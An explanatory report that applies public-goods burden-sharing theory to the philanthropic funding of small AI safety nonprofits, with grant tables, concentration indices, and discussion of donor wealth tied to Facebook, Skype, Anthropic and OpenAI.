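# Philanthropic funders behind small AI safety organizations

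## Why small contributors are a puzzle for burden-sharing theory

Small AI safety organizations are mostly nonprofits that study how advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe and how to prevent one. Some run experiments on AI models; others train researchers or track the industry's progress. They sell very little, so they depend on grants, and much of the money comes from a few wealthy people. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna give mostly on the advice of Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the online grantmaking platform Manifund, ranks Coefficient Giving as by far the biggest funder in the field. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

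A lower risk of AI catastrophe benefits nearly everyone, and in the standard theory of how groups pay for shared benefits, the largest members pay most while the small ones pay little or nothing. Yet small AI safety organizations seem to spend all they have on the problem, while governments and technology companies appear to devote only a small fraction of their far greater resources to it. Whether this is an exception to the theory depends on who funds the small organizations.

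### Public goods, free-riding and burden-sharing

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) classes a good as public if non-payers can't feasibly be kept from enjoying it, or if one more person can enjoy it at little or no extra cost. AI risk reduction largely meets both conditions. If a laboratory publishes a dependable way to catch an AI model deceiving its operators, and developers adopt it, a farmer who has never heard of the laboratory is a little safer, and no one else is less safe as a result. Some safety work is a less pure public good because it also benefits whoever does it. For example, a company that makes its model follow instructions more reliably lowers a shared risk and also has a better product to sell.

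Free-riding means enjoying a public good while leaving its cost to others. Burden-sharing is how the cost is divided among those who benefit. A party overcontributes when its share of the cost exceeds its share of the resources or of the benefit, and it can overcontribute by one measure but not the other. A retired teacher who gives a tenth of her pension to AI safety gives a larger share of her resources than a billionaire who gives one percent, though the billionaire's gift is thousands of times larger.

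### How self-interest puts the cost on one party

The economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser tried to explain NATO's finances. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0 percent of its national product on defence, while Luxembourg spent 1.7 percent. Some observers attributed such gaps to American moral superiority or to a lack of responsibility in other countries. Olson and Zeckhauser asked whether national interest alone would produce them.

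A country that buys another unit of defence pays the full cost but considers only its own benefit, not its allies'. It therefore buys until the benefit it gets from the next unit only equals the cost. Its allies' purchases protect it too, so each unit they buy is one fewer it needs to buy itself. Suppose one country, Big Atlantis, values defence more than its ally, Little Atlantis. Big Atlantis buys up to its own stopping point, which is past the level at which Little Atlantis would have stopped, so Little Atlantis has no reason to buy anything. The exploitation hypothesis, as economists call it, predicts that the largest member will bear a disproportionate share of the cost.

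Olson and Zeckhauser use "largest" to mean the member that places the highest absolute value on the good, and they use national income only as a stand-in for that value when they analyze data. The distinction matters a great deal in AI safety, because one rich and worried person could be "larger" than a government whose leaders seldom think about the subject.

A small calculation makes the logic exact. Two parties each start with wealth w and give an amount g to AI safety. Both enjoy the total, G. Each has utility

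w − g + a·ln(G),

which is the money it keeps plus the value it gets from safety. The number a measures how much the party cares, and the logarithm makes each further dollar of safety worth less than the one before. An extra dollar costs the giver 1 and brings it a/G in value. So each party wants giving to continue until G equals its own a, and no further.

If a is 90 for the first party and 10 for the second, they would pay $90 and $10 alone. Together, the only stable split is $90 and $0. Once the first party has paid $90, another dollar would bring the second party only 10/90 of a dollar in value, or about 11 cents, so it pays nothing. A split of $80 and $10 would not last, because the second party would get only about 11 cents of value from its last dollar. It would cut its gift to zero, and the first party would fill the gap.

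For the group, an extra dollar is worth 90/G plus 10/G, which equals its cost when G is 100. The group ends up 10 short of that amount. The first party gets 90 percent of the benefit and pays 100 percent of the cost, so it overcontributes by ten percentage points. Wealth does not affect this result, and the second party would pay nothing even if it were a hundred times richer than the first.

The shortfall depends on how concern is distributed. If the two parties cared equally, with a = 50 each, they would provide 50 in total, half of the optimum. A hundred parties with a = 1 each would provide 1 in total. A single very concerned funder carries an outsized burden, but the group comes much closer to the optimum than it would if the same concern were divided among many.

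### What softens the prediction

The result is so stark largely because the example leaves out income effects. A party that has already given away 90 feels the loss of the next dollar no more than it felt the first. Olson and Zeckhauser thought that income effects were probably very important in practice, and with them a small party will often give something. Suppose two parties have wealth of 200 and 100 and the same utility function, ln(w − g) + 3·ln(G), where w is a party's wealth, g is its gift and G is the total given. Each further dollar is then harder to give up. In equilibrium, the parties give 140 and 40. Both now contribute, but the richer party gives 70 percent of its wealth and the poorer 40 percent, so the burden is still disproportionate, though less so than in the first example.

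Large contributors no longer bear a disproportionate share of the burden in the extreme case where people spend all of any extra income on the shared good. Olson and Zeckhauser call such a good "superior". An ally's help then frees up money that goes straight back into the common effort. Their example is Britain between 1941 and 1944, which kept up its war effort as American forces grew. Donors who believe that an AI catastrophe is close might behave the same way.

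In the model, both parties also buy at the same constant cost, and their contributions simply add up. A small country might raise its first few battalions cheaply, which would lift its spending above zero. Olson and Zeckhauser doubted that cost differences could overturn their result, because countries differ so much more in how they value defence. That reply is weaker for research, where a few specialists may find a technique that a ministry could not have bought at many times the price. A total in dollars would then leave out much of what they supplied.

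Private benefits also weaken the prediction. Portugal had the second-smallest economy of the fourteen NATO members in the data and the second-highest defence spending relative to income, at 7.7 percent. Olson and Zeckhauser observe that the troops Portugal raised to suppress the independence movement in Angola both served a national aim and strengthened the alliance. Later economists built models of such dual-purpose spending, called joint product models, which Sandler (1993) discusses alongside the pure public good model in *The Economic Theory of Alliances*. Donors may get private benefits too, since many people enjoy the act of giving.

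Members have no incentive to stop contributing early if each pays a fixed percentage of the cost of every additional unit of the shared good, in proportion to what it gains from that unit. NATO shared the cost of common pipelines and depots by negotiated percentages, and for that spending the pattern reversed. Countries with larger incomes tended to spend a smaller fraction of their income on infrastructure (a rank correlation of −.538). No comparable agreement binds the states, companies and donors that benefit from AI safety. In Olson and Zeckhauser's view, bargaining would not obviously help the large party either, because its threat to withdraw is hard to believe when it would lose the most by withdrawing.

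The evidence for the main prediction is moderate. Across the fourteen NATO members, the rank correlation between national product and the share of it spent on defence was .490, significant at the 5 percent level. Contributions to the United Nations, measured against each member's quota, showed the same tendency among 97 countries (.404). For foreign aid, the correlation was .770 in one data set and .439 in another, which fell just short of significance, and Olson and Zeckhauser declined to draw a firm conclusion. A few small, generous members are compatible with these results, but a whole field in which small members seemed to lead would be harder to reconcile with the theory.

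### Why the nonprofits look like a counterexample

Redwood Research is a nonprofit laboratory known for its work on AI control, methods for getting useful work from AI models safely even if they are untrustworthy. Readers can use its tax filings, in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, to compare its spending with its income, much as Olson and Zeckhauser did for countries.

| Year | Gifts received | Total revenue | Spending | Spending relative to revenue |
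|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.90m | $13.90m | $2.34m | 17% |
| 2022 | $11.97m | $12.05m | $12.76m | 106% |
| 2023 | $9.40m | $10.04m | $12.59m | 125% |
| 2024 | $0.01m | $0.02m | $2.92m | about 132 times |

Redwood's ratio of spending to revenue is a poor measure of its generosity. At 106 percent, it looks very high next to the 9.0 percent of national product that the United States spent on defence. It was far higher in 2024, when Redwood took in $22,060 and spent $2.9 million. But Redwood was drawing down money from earlier years, and it still had assets of $6.56 million at the end of 2024.

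The answer depends on how "own resources" is defined. Redwood's 2024 spending was 35 percent of its net assets at the start of the year, but those reserves were mostly unspent gifts. If only money that did not come from donations counts, Redwood spent 168 times its own resources in 2022, when that money totaled $75,894. Gifts made up about 98 percent of its revenue over the four years.

A country's defence spending as a share of national product shows how it chose among competing uses, because the product exists whether or not the country buys defence. Redwood's revenue exists because somebody wanted safety research and paid Redwood to do it, so its income and its contribution are largely the same dollars. Almost any charity that spends its grants on schedule should have a ratio of contribution to income near 100 percent, whatever its cause and however large or small its sacrifice.

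### Donor, fund and grantee

Sorting this out requires distinguishing the parties a grant passes through. The ultimate donor is the person or institution whose wealth pays for the grant. Moskovitz and Tuna are the ultimate donors of most of the money that Coefficient Giving has moved, which they give through their foundation, Good Ventures. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, the couple have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own.

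A fund recommends or makes grants but does not have to own the money. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, the organization's staff investigate and recommend grants, which are then awarded by various entities, including Good Ventures, donor-advised funds (charitable accounts from which a donor suggests grants) and two affiliated nonprofits. Most of the staff work for entities that make no grants. The grantee, such as Redwood, does the work and spends the money.

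Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $10.7 million to Redwood over 18 months, and Good Ventures lists the same grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $1,274,000 for Redwood, with Jaan Tallinn as the source. Together these come to $11,974,000, exactly what Redwood reported in gifts for 2022. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, which suggests that Redwood recorded both grants in full that year. If so, two households provided all of its gifts for 2022.

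Fund names can lead a reader to count too few payers or too many. Open Philanthropy recommended an earlier set of four grants to Redwood, worth $9.42 million, but Good Ventures lists only two of them, worth $8.79 million, so some $630,000 apparently came by another route. According to Manifund, Moskovitz joined Tallinn in 2026 as a second funder in the main grant round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so counting that fund and Coefficient Giving as two separate payers now counts one household twice.

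The donors and their adviser are legally separate, but their leadership overlaps. Tuna chairs both of Coefficient Giving's governing boards, and Moskovitz sits on both. In 2025 Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page described the couple as the source of most of the money for its grants and operating costs.

### Whose burden is it?

On the pass-through view, a nonprofit that appears to overcontribute is spending its donors' contributions. Taxpayers bear the burden of defence, even though the army spends the money. By the same reasoning, called look-through attribution, a grant counts as the contribution of whoever supplied the money.

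Redwood's recent history fits this view well. After a year in which it took in almost no gifts and spent $2.9 million, it received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* put the fund's latest recommendation for Redwood at more than $70 million over two years. The increase came from a donor's adviser deciding to spend more, not from any new wealth of Redwood's own. Kairos, which began in mid-2024 and works to bring talented people into AI safety, has likewise raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. Other groups have several funders. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI names Schmidt Sciences and the Survival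 and Flourishing Fund alongside Coefficient Giving. Look-through attribution handles that case by dividing the credit among the donors.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that infrastructure like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He has an interest in making this claim, but Redwood's accounts support it, at least as far as funding is concerned.

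Olson and Zeckhauser predict that the party that values the good most pays most. If the pass-through view is right, the nonprofits are not a counterexample, and the prediction seems to hold. But it can't be tested by inferring how much a donor values safety from how much the donor pays, because the biggest payer would then always count as the "largest" party, and no pattern of giving could contradict the theory. Olson and Zeckhauser avoided this problem by measuring size by national income. Measured by resources, even a multibillionaire is small beside the government of a rich country, so the puzzle remains, but it concerns the donors rather than the nonprofits.

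One rival account holds that the small groups make their own contribution. A grant produces nothing until someone has an idea worth funding and does the work, and people may have given up better-paid or safer careers to do it. An update from Coefficient Giving lends this some support, reporting more promising projects than people to work on them. If skilled people are the scarcest input, an account that credits everything to the donor leaves them out. But the same update also describes grantmakers who pressed grantees for bigger plans, encouraged them to budget for higher salaries, and treated creating missing organizations as part of their job, so some of the ambition comes from the funder too.

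The other rival explanation is that the AI industry ultimately pays, because the donors' fortunes come from it. Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would generate $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. He expects Coefficient Giving, a favourite of Anthropic executives, to be one of two main channels for the money. If it arrives and a good part of it goes to safety, the large actors will be paying after all, through their shareholders.

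This account describes the past less well. According to Smith, most of the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has given away came from Moskovitz and Tuna, whose fortune began with Facebook, and the $370 billion is a forecast that depends on stock listings that have not happened yet. A founder who gives away stock is also spending personal wealth, and the gift does not change the company's safety budget. Supporters of the industry account can reply that the stock is valuable because the company builds the systems that create the risk, so its owners are paying towards a cost they helped to cause.

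## How concentrated the funding is

Manifund's Trace database covers $3.5 billion of AI safety funding from more than 800 funders. That count is a poor guide to how much the field depends on any one funder, because it gives someone who donated $500 the same weight as Coefficient Giving. Amounts are more useful, and Manifund's bulletin estimates them for thirteen funders. The table uses the November 1, 2026 edition.

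| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Adviser and grantmaker, with most of its money from Moskovitz and Tuna | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors, with some funds of its own | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that makes grants and investments | $30m | $100m |
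| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund based in Britain and Sweden | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant process for Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | Grant platform launched in July 2026 | $0 | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15m | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m |
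| BlueDot Impact | Training organization that began making grants at scale in 2026 | about $0 | $11m |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German technology investor Jan Beckers | no figure | about $10m |
| Manifund | Open grantmaking platform | $6m | $8m |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in 2026 | $1.2m | $4m |
| **Total** | | **$566m** | **$1,852m** |

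Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72 percent of the 2025 total and 54 percent of the total expected for 2026. The list covers grantmakers, so it leaves out government programmes and AI companies' spending on their own safety work. It also omits some private funders, such as the Future of Life Institute, which made eight grants worth $7.08 million in 2025. Adding those grants would lower Coefficient's 2025 share by less than one percentage point.

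### Why sources give different totals

Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure matters most, but it is hard to determine. In Coefficient's public grants database, Manifund counted $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85.0 million from the GCR Opportunities Fund, which covers global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient reports $351 million for 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, which means bringing people into the field and training them.

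The database total includes a fund that is not only about AI, while Coefficient's own total appears to leave out its AI policy work. But scope alone doesn't explain the gap. A fund for all AI work should be larger than a portfolio without policy, but it is $27 million smaller. Some fieldbuilding grants may be in the GCR Opportunities Fund, or the database may be missing grants. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) provides some evidence of missing grants. It reports more than 200 grants for technical safety alone, worth $157 million, while the database lists only 189 for the whole AI fund.

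The gap is much wider for 2026. The two funds list $286.9 million so far, less than the $352 million that Coefficient Giving says it committed in August alone. According to Manifund, three grants that Coefficient has announced, worth at least $240 million together, are missing from the database.

The $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026 belongs to the same portfolio as the $351 million, so on a like-for-like basis its giving would nearly triple, compared with the rise of about 2.4 times shown in the table. The $1 billion is a forecast, and the outlook changed considerably within the year. In March, Coefficient's chief executive warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because the organization would prioritize longer-term growth if it had to choose.

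The figures on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's own pages closely match the table. The fund expected to distribute $34.92 million in its 2025 round (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025) and now expects to distribute $63.64 million in its main 2026 round. Not all of this is for AI safety. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts the AI portion of the 2025 round at about $29 million, with biosecurity the next largest cause at $2.5 million. Of the 2025 recommendations, $9.7 million were matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money from others.

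The other large figures for 2026 are softer:

- The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate. In June the foundation said it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that also includes biological and cyber risks, but by November it had not published a list.
- Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that it has since taken down.
- Macroscopic plans to give "up to" $100 million across all its causes, which include animal welfare.
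- Astralis planned to mobilize about $100 million in 2026, but its goal of making $100 million in grants is for 2027.

Together, these four account for $650 million, or just over three quarters of what Manifund expects from everyone other than Coefficient.

### The concentration index

The concentration index, which economists call the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of the funders' shares:

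H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²,

where each s is one funder's share of the total, written as a fraction. A single funder gives an index of 1, four equal funders give 0.25, and a hundred equal funders give 0.01. Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated.

In 2025, Coefficient's squared share is 0.722², or 0.522. The other seven funders with a figure for that year together add 0.019, so the index is about 0.54, which corresponds to fewer than two funders of equal size. For 2026, Coefficient contributes 0.292, the OpenAI Foundation 0.018, Longview 0.012 and the remaining ten funders together 0.008. The index for that year is therefore 0.33, which corresponds to about three funders of equal size.

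Coefficient's share falls even though it expects to give far more. The combined total for the other funders in the table rises from $157 million to $852 million, but much of that growth is in the four soft figures. The fall in the index is therefore less certain than its high level in 2025.

| Calculation | Coefficient's share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, Manifund's figures | 72% | 0.54 |
| 2025, with Coefficient at $351m | 69% | 0.50 |
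| 2026, Manifund's figures | 54% | 0.33 |
| 2026, without the OpenAI Foundation | 62% | 0.42 |
| 2026, with the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis at half | 65% | 0.45 |

The OpenAI Foundation accounts for about two fifths of the expected fall in concentration. If it gives less than Manifund estimates, or gives most of its money to projects with little connection to AI safety, funding will remain more concentrated than the headline figure suggests.

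Double counting has less effect. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund, so this amount appears in two rows. BlueDot has received money from Coefficient and now makes grants itself, and the Long-Term Future Fund is putting about $2 million of its remaining money into Lightcone Commons. But removing BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund from the 2026 list would raise Coefficient's share by less than one percentage point.

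A more serious doubt is that Manifund's list may leave out some funders. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that climate philanthropy in 2023, at roughly $9 billion to $15 billion, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That would put AI safety philanthropy at $450 million to $750 million in 2024. Coefficient committed $168 million that year to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, or 22 to 37 percent of that total, and its policy grants would raise the share. The comparison is very rough, but it suggests that either Manifund's list misses a good deal of giving or Coefficient used a broader definition of AI safety. The same article still describes Coefficient and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding".

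### Counting donors instead of funds

So far, the index counts each fund as a separate payer, which is reasonable for measuring who decides on grants. Look-through attribution instead counts the people whose money the funds distribute, which raises measured concentration in one way and lowers it in another.

The same donors finance several funds. According to Manifund, Tallinn supplies $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million of the $63.13 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its 2026 main round. Both also give through Lightcone Commons. At its launch, Tallinn offered $10 million if others gave as much, and Moskovitz offered about $5 million for the first round. Moskovitz's money therefore appears in three rows of the table. If all of Coefficient's AI money also came from him and Tuna, their household would supply about 56 percent of the expected 2026 total, compared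 with the 54 percent listed under Coefficient.

But Coefficient no longer directs only one couple's money. Tuna told Stanford PACS that more than $200 million of what it directed in 2025 came from other donors. That was roughly a fifth of its total for the year, which was over $1 billion across all causes. Coefficient Giving says the amount from other donors had more than doubled in a year.

Nobody has published a figure for how much of Coefficient Giving's money from outside donors went to AI safety. Some of its best-known multi-donor funds work on lead exposure and economic growth. Coefficient says that in AI safety it usually advises other donors on their own giving instead of pooling their money. The outside share could therefore be smaller for AI safety than for the organization as a whole.

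Two hypothetical cases give a sense of the range of concentration. In the first, all of Coefficient's AI money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. In the second, a fifth of that money comes from many small outside donors, and each of the remaining funds in the table counts as one donor.

| | Household's share | Index by donor |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, all of Coefficient's AI money from the household | 72% | 0.54 |
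| 2025, a fifth from outside | 58% | 0.35 |
| 2026, all of Coefficient's AI money from the household | 56% | 0.35 |
| 2026, a fifth from outside | 45% | 0.24 |

For the field as a whole, the overlap between funds adds less than two percentage points to the household's share, because Coefficient is so much larger than the other two funds Moskovitz gives through. The unknown amount of outside money inside Coefficient has a larger effect, and it lowers the concentration. But more donors do not always mean more independent decisions. Coefficient advises over 20 individual donors on AI safety, and their grants may reflect its judgment as well as their own.

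Separate fund names can be much more misleading for a single grantee. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI, all of it from Tallinn. In 2026 the fund recommended $875,000, but $771,000 of this, or 88 percent, was Moskovitz's money. FAR.AI still lists both the fund and Coefficient as supporters, though Moskovitz's household is also behind most of Coefficient's giving. The household's money made up 84 percent of the fund's 2026 recommendation for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress.

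In the 2026 round, 70 of the 115 grants draw on money from both Tallinn and a second donor, and the other 45 on Tallinn's alone. All of the fund's money came from Tallinn in 2025, so the second donor made its funding more diverse. But a group that already relied on Coefficient may have received more money from him without gaining a new source of funding.

The AI Safety Fund, a pool of over $10 million that leading AI companies set up with philanthropists in 2023, has a similar overlap. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn as philanthropic partners, alongside companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. A group with grants from this pool, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences could name three funders, though two of them had also contributed to the pool.

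Some of the newer money is more clearly separate. Astralis draws on "well over a dozen donors across several countries", and no single one dominates. Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years through the GTR AI Safety Fund. Even over three years, that is only about €17 million a year, and Coefficient now makes single grants several times as large.

### The large grants of 2026

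Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organization led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that aims to do rigorous alignment research on a bigger scale. It is the largest AI safety grant Coefficient has made. Coefficient also made a two-year grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research and recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch. The Epoch grant is more than double everything Coefficient had given Epoch in the previous four years.

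These three grants total at least $298 million, while Manifund expects the eight smallest funders on its list to give about $202 million combined in 2026. The grant to Resolution is two and a half times the size of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's entire main round. Coefficient made most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks in 2026.

Small funders can matter despite their small share of the funding. In August 2023, four people with grantmaking budgets from Manifund gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, an alignment research group. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). The first grant was less than a thousandth the size of Coefficient's, so an index based on dollars gives it almost no weight, although Timaeus may not have existed without it.

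Large commitments also make the yearly totals uneven. Coefficient counts a grant when it commits the money, but the grantee may spend it over several years. Spread over their terms, the grants to Redwood and Epoch come to about $35 million and $23 million a year, compared with the $138 million they add to commitments in 2026. If Coefficient committed little in 2027, its share for that year would fall sharply, even though both groups would still be spending its money.

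### How much single organizations rely on their largest donor

Coefficient Giving says many of its top grantees want to get only a minority of their funding from any one source. Some well-known groups are far from that. The table compares the largest identifiable source for six organizations. The percentages have different denominators because the available records differ.

| Organization | Largest identifiable source | Amount | What it amounts to |
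|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Good Ventures, on Open Philanthropy's advice | $10.7m in 2022 | About 89% of that year's gifts |
| FAR.AI | Coefficient Giving | $28.7m over three years | Up to about 96% of an announced package |
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | $68m over three years | About 97% of the two grants compared, per year |
| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient Giving | $25.6m over three years | At least 36% of all money raised |
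| METR | Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | up to $2.2m in 2026 | Share of revenue unknown |
| MIRI | Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | up to $1.6m in 2025 | Share of revenue unknown |

Redwood's figure is the firmest, because the funders' grant lists match its tax filing. Tallinn supplied the remaining 11 percent.

FAR.AI described its recent package of more than $30 million as multi-funder support. The Longterm Wiki (2026), a machine-compiled reference site, copies a record of a $28,675,000 grant to FAR.AI from Coefficient in September 2025. If that grant is part of the package, Coefficient is paying for nearly all of FAR.AI's expansion, and the other funders together supplied only about 4 percent of a $30 million total, or somewhat more if the total was higher.

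Epoch's grant from Coefficient is worth about $22.7 million a year, and Epoch is due to receive $646,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Coefficient's share of the combined amount is about 97 percent. Epoch may have other income, which would lower that share, but it would need more than $22 million a year beyond these two grants for Coefficient's share to fall below half.

### Why a single year can mislead

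If a group records a three-year grant as revenue all in one year, it can look almost wholly dependent on its main donor that year and free of that donor the next. Redwood apparently recorded its 18-month grant this way in 2022. If FAR.AI does the same with Coefficient's $28.7 million in 2025, Coefficient would account for 97 percent of that year's funding, counting only that grant and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's. In 2026 its share would be zero, and the smaller fund would look like the main supporter. Spreading the grant evenly over three years puts Coefficient's share at about 91 or 92 percent in both years, which reflects the group's actual dependence much more closely.

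Redwood's accounts for 2024 are an extreme case of the same problem. It took in almost nothing that year and covered its expenses with earlier grants, so the largest donor's share of revenue is a share of very little money. Comparing grants with spending is more informative. Redwood's latest grant works out at about $35 million a year, nearly three times the $12.8 million it spent in 2022, its highest annual spending up to 2024. Unless Redwood expands a great deal, that grant alone could cover its whole budget.

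Tax filings can also credit a group with money that belongs to someone else's project. In 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the receiving charity for $851,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for two other projects, AI Impacts and the Eisenstat Research Program. A filing that counted this as MIRI's revenue would overstate how much MIRI's own work relies on Tallinn and Moskovitz.

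### Groups that do not fit the pattern

BlueDot is less dependent on Coefficient than Redwood or FAR.AI appears to be. Its chief executive said in September 2026 that it had raised $71 million in total, and Coefficient's 2025 grant makes up 36 percent of that. Coefficient's total share is probably higher, because it also funded BlueDot to take over a programme that helps people change careers. Still, a large part of BlueDot's money could come from other funders.

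In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, Tallinn offered METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, $775,000 outright and another $1.43 million as a matching pledge. METR received nothing from Moskovitz in that round. The matching pledge discourages dependence on a single funder, since METR can claim it only by finding other donors.

The same was true of MIRI in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.61 million for it, of which $1.39 million was a matching pledge. The fund's matching rates vary, but at a one-to-one rate, MIRI would have needed $1.39 million from other donors to collect the full pledge. Tallinn would then have supplied about 54 percent of the combined $3 million.

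## Donor fortunes tied to AI companies

Most of the money small AI safety groups have spent so far came from shares in Facebook and Skype. Much of the money they hope to receive next is in shares of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models many of them study. These newer fortunes are far larger, but most of that wealth is still held as stock or only pledged, and its value can change by billions of dollars in a week.

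### Facebook money and an early stake in Anthropic

After Facebook, Moskovitz co-founded the work-management software company Asana. He and Tuna launched Good Ventures in 2011, around the time Facebook went public. Technology billionaires had rarely turned to charity so early in their careers, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* The publication, whose primary funder is Coefficient Giving, gave figures in March 2026 that imply Moskovitz was worth about $10 billion. Coefficient expects to commit $1 billion to AI safety this year, about a tenth of that amount, though the net worth estimate may exclude money already in the couple's foundation.

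Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first funding round. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, a spokesperson told the New York Times that he and his wife moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. The amount available for charity still depends on Anthropic's share price as long as the nonprofit holds the shares.

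### Tallinn's case for investing in AI

Tallinn made his first fortune at Skype and then invested in AI companies, including Anthropic, where he joined the same funding round as Moskovitz. His policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. Critics often ask why someone who fears the technology would help fund it.

He gives three reasons for investing in Anthropic. First, well-known AI founders can easily raise money, so Anthropic would probably have got it from venture capitalists without him. Second, he gives more when he is richer. Third, the world needs his giving most if AI advances quickly, which is when his AI shares should be worth most, so the investment is a hedge.

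The argument depends heavily on whether other investors would have replaced Tallinn's money. Critics reply that without two investors known for their concern about AI risk, Anthropic would have had a harder start and might have lost support among safety researchers. Tallinn doubts that it would have raised less, but accepts that such investors may have helped it recruit. He also concedes that nobody can be sure whether the safety work he funds outweighs the extra competition between AI companies.

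Another objection is to investing on the grounds that one's own refusal would make no difference. One investor's refusal may change nothing, but if every worried investor refused, the effect could be large. Tallinn calls the criticism fair. Wei Dai, a researcher, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly to avoid signalling approval of its plans and partly because a stake might have biased his thinking.

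Tallinn admits that he can't easily sell shares in a private company, so the proceeds would arrive too late if a catastrophe came soon. He has said that illiquidity and cryptocurrency prices limit his grants. He has also said that about half of his philanthropy does not appear on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list. If that was still true in 2025 and the unlisted half also went to AI safety, counting it would lower Coefficient's share of that year's funding from 72 to about 68 percent.

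### Anthropic's listing and its founders' pledge

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The company raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50 but had fallen to $87.64 by the close on November 23. OpenAI appears not to have listed by then, although Smith reported in September that both companies planned to list in 2026.

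All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares in the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million shares for each of them. The pledge was worth $37.8 billion in March, according to Transformer. In October it was worth about $79 billion at the last private price, according to Sataua's (2026) *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, and $112 billion at the offer price. The increase came entirely from the rising value of the founders' shares.

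The pledges by Anthropic's founders are not legally binding. The company's prospectus describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when they will give or to whom. They also can't sell their shares freely for up to a year after the listing, although they may be able to sell some after about 180 days.

Keeping the pledge would reduce the founders' wealth but have very little effect on their control. A special share gives them 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a founder keeps a say in how to cast those votes as long as he or she holds at least 2 percent of the ordinary shares he or she had at the listing. A founder who gave away 80 percent would still be well above that threshold. This removes one common reason for founders to put off giving.

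The people Transformer interviewed were fairly hopeful. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and strong critic of effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar), expects Anthropic's staff to honour most of their pledges. David Callahan, the founder of *Inside Philanthropy*, thinks they will follow through eventually, but says very rich people often give little at first because they are busy. The philosopher Émile Torres is more doubtful, noting that people's values can change once they have the money.

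### Employee gifts and the company's own shares

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its share donation programme. The company adds three shares for each one donated by employees whose offer letters date from before May 17, 2024, and one for each share donated by newer staff. A $1 million gift of stock from a longer-serving employee can therefore bring charities $4 million.

Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense to match the shares its employees donated in August 2026 and settled it in October with about 28 million new non-voting shares, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. The match alone was larger than the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects all thirteen funders on its list to give to AI safety this year. But the shares can go to any eligible charity, and donors may leave them in donor-advised funds for years.

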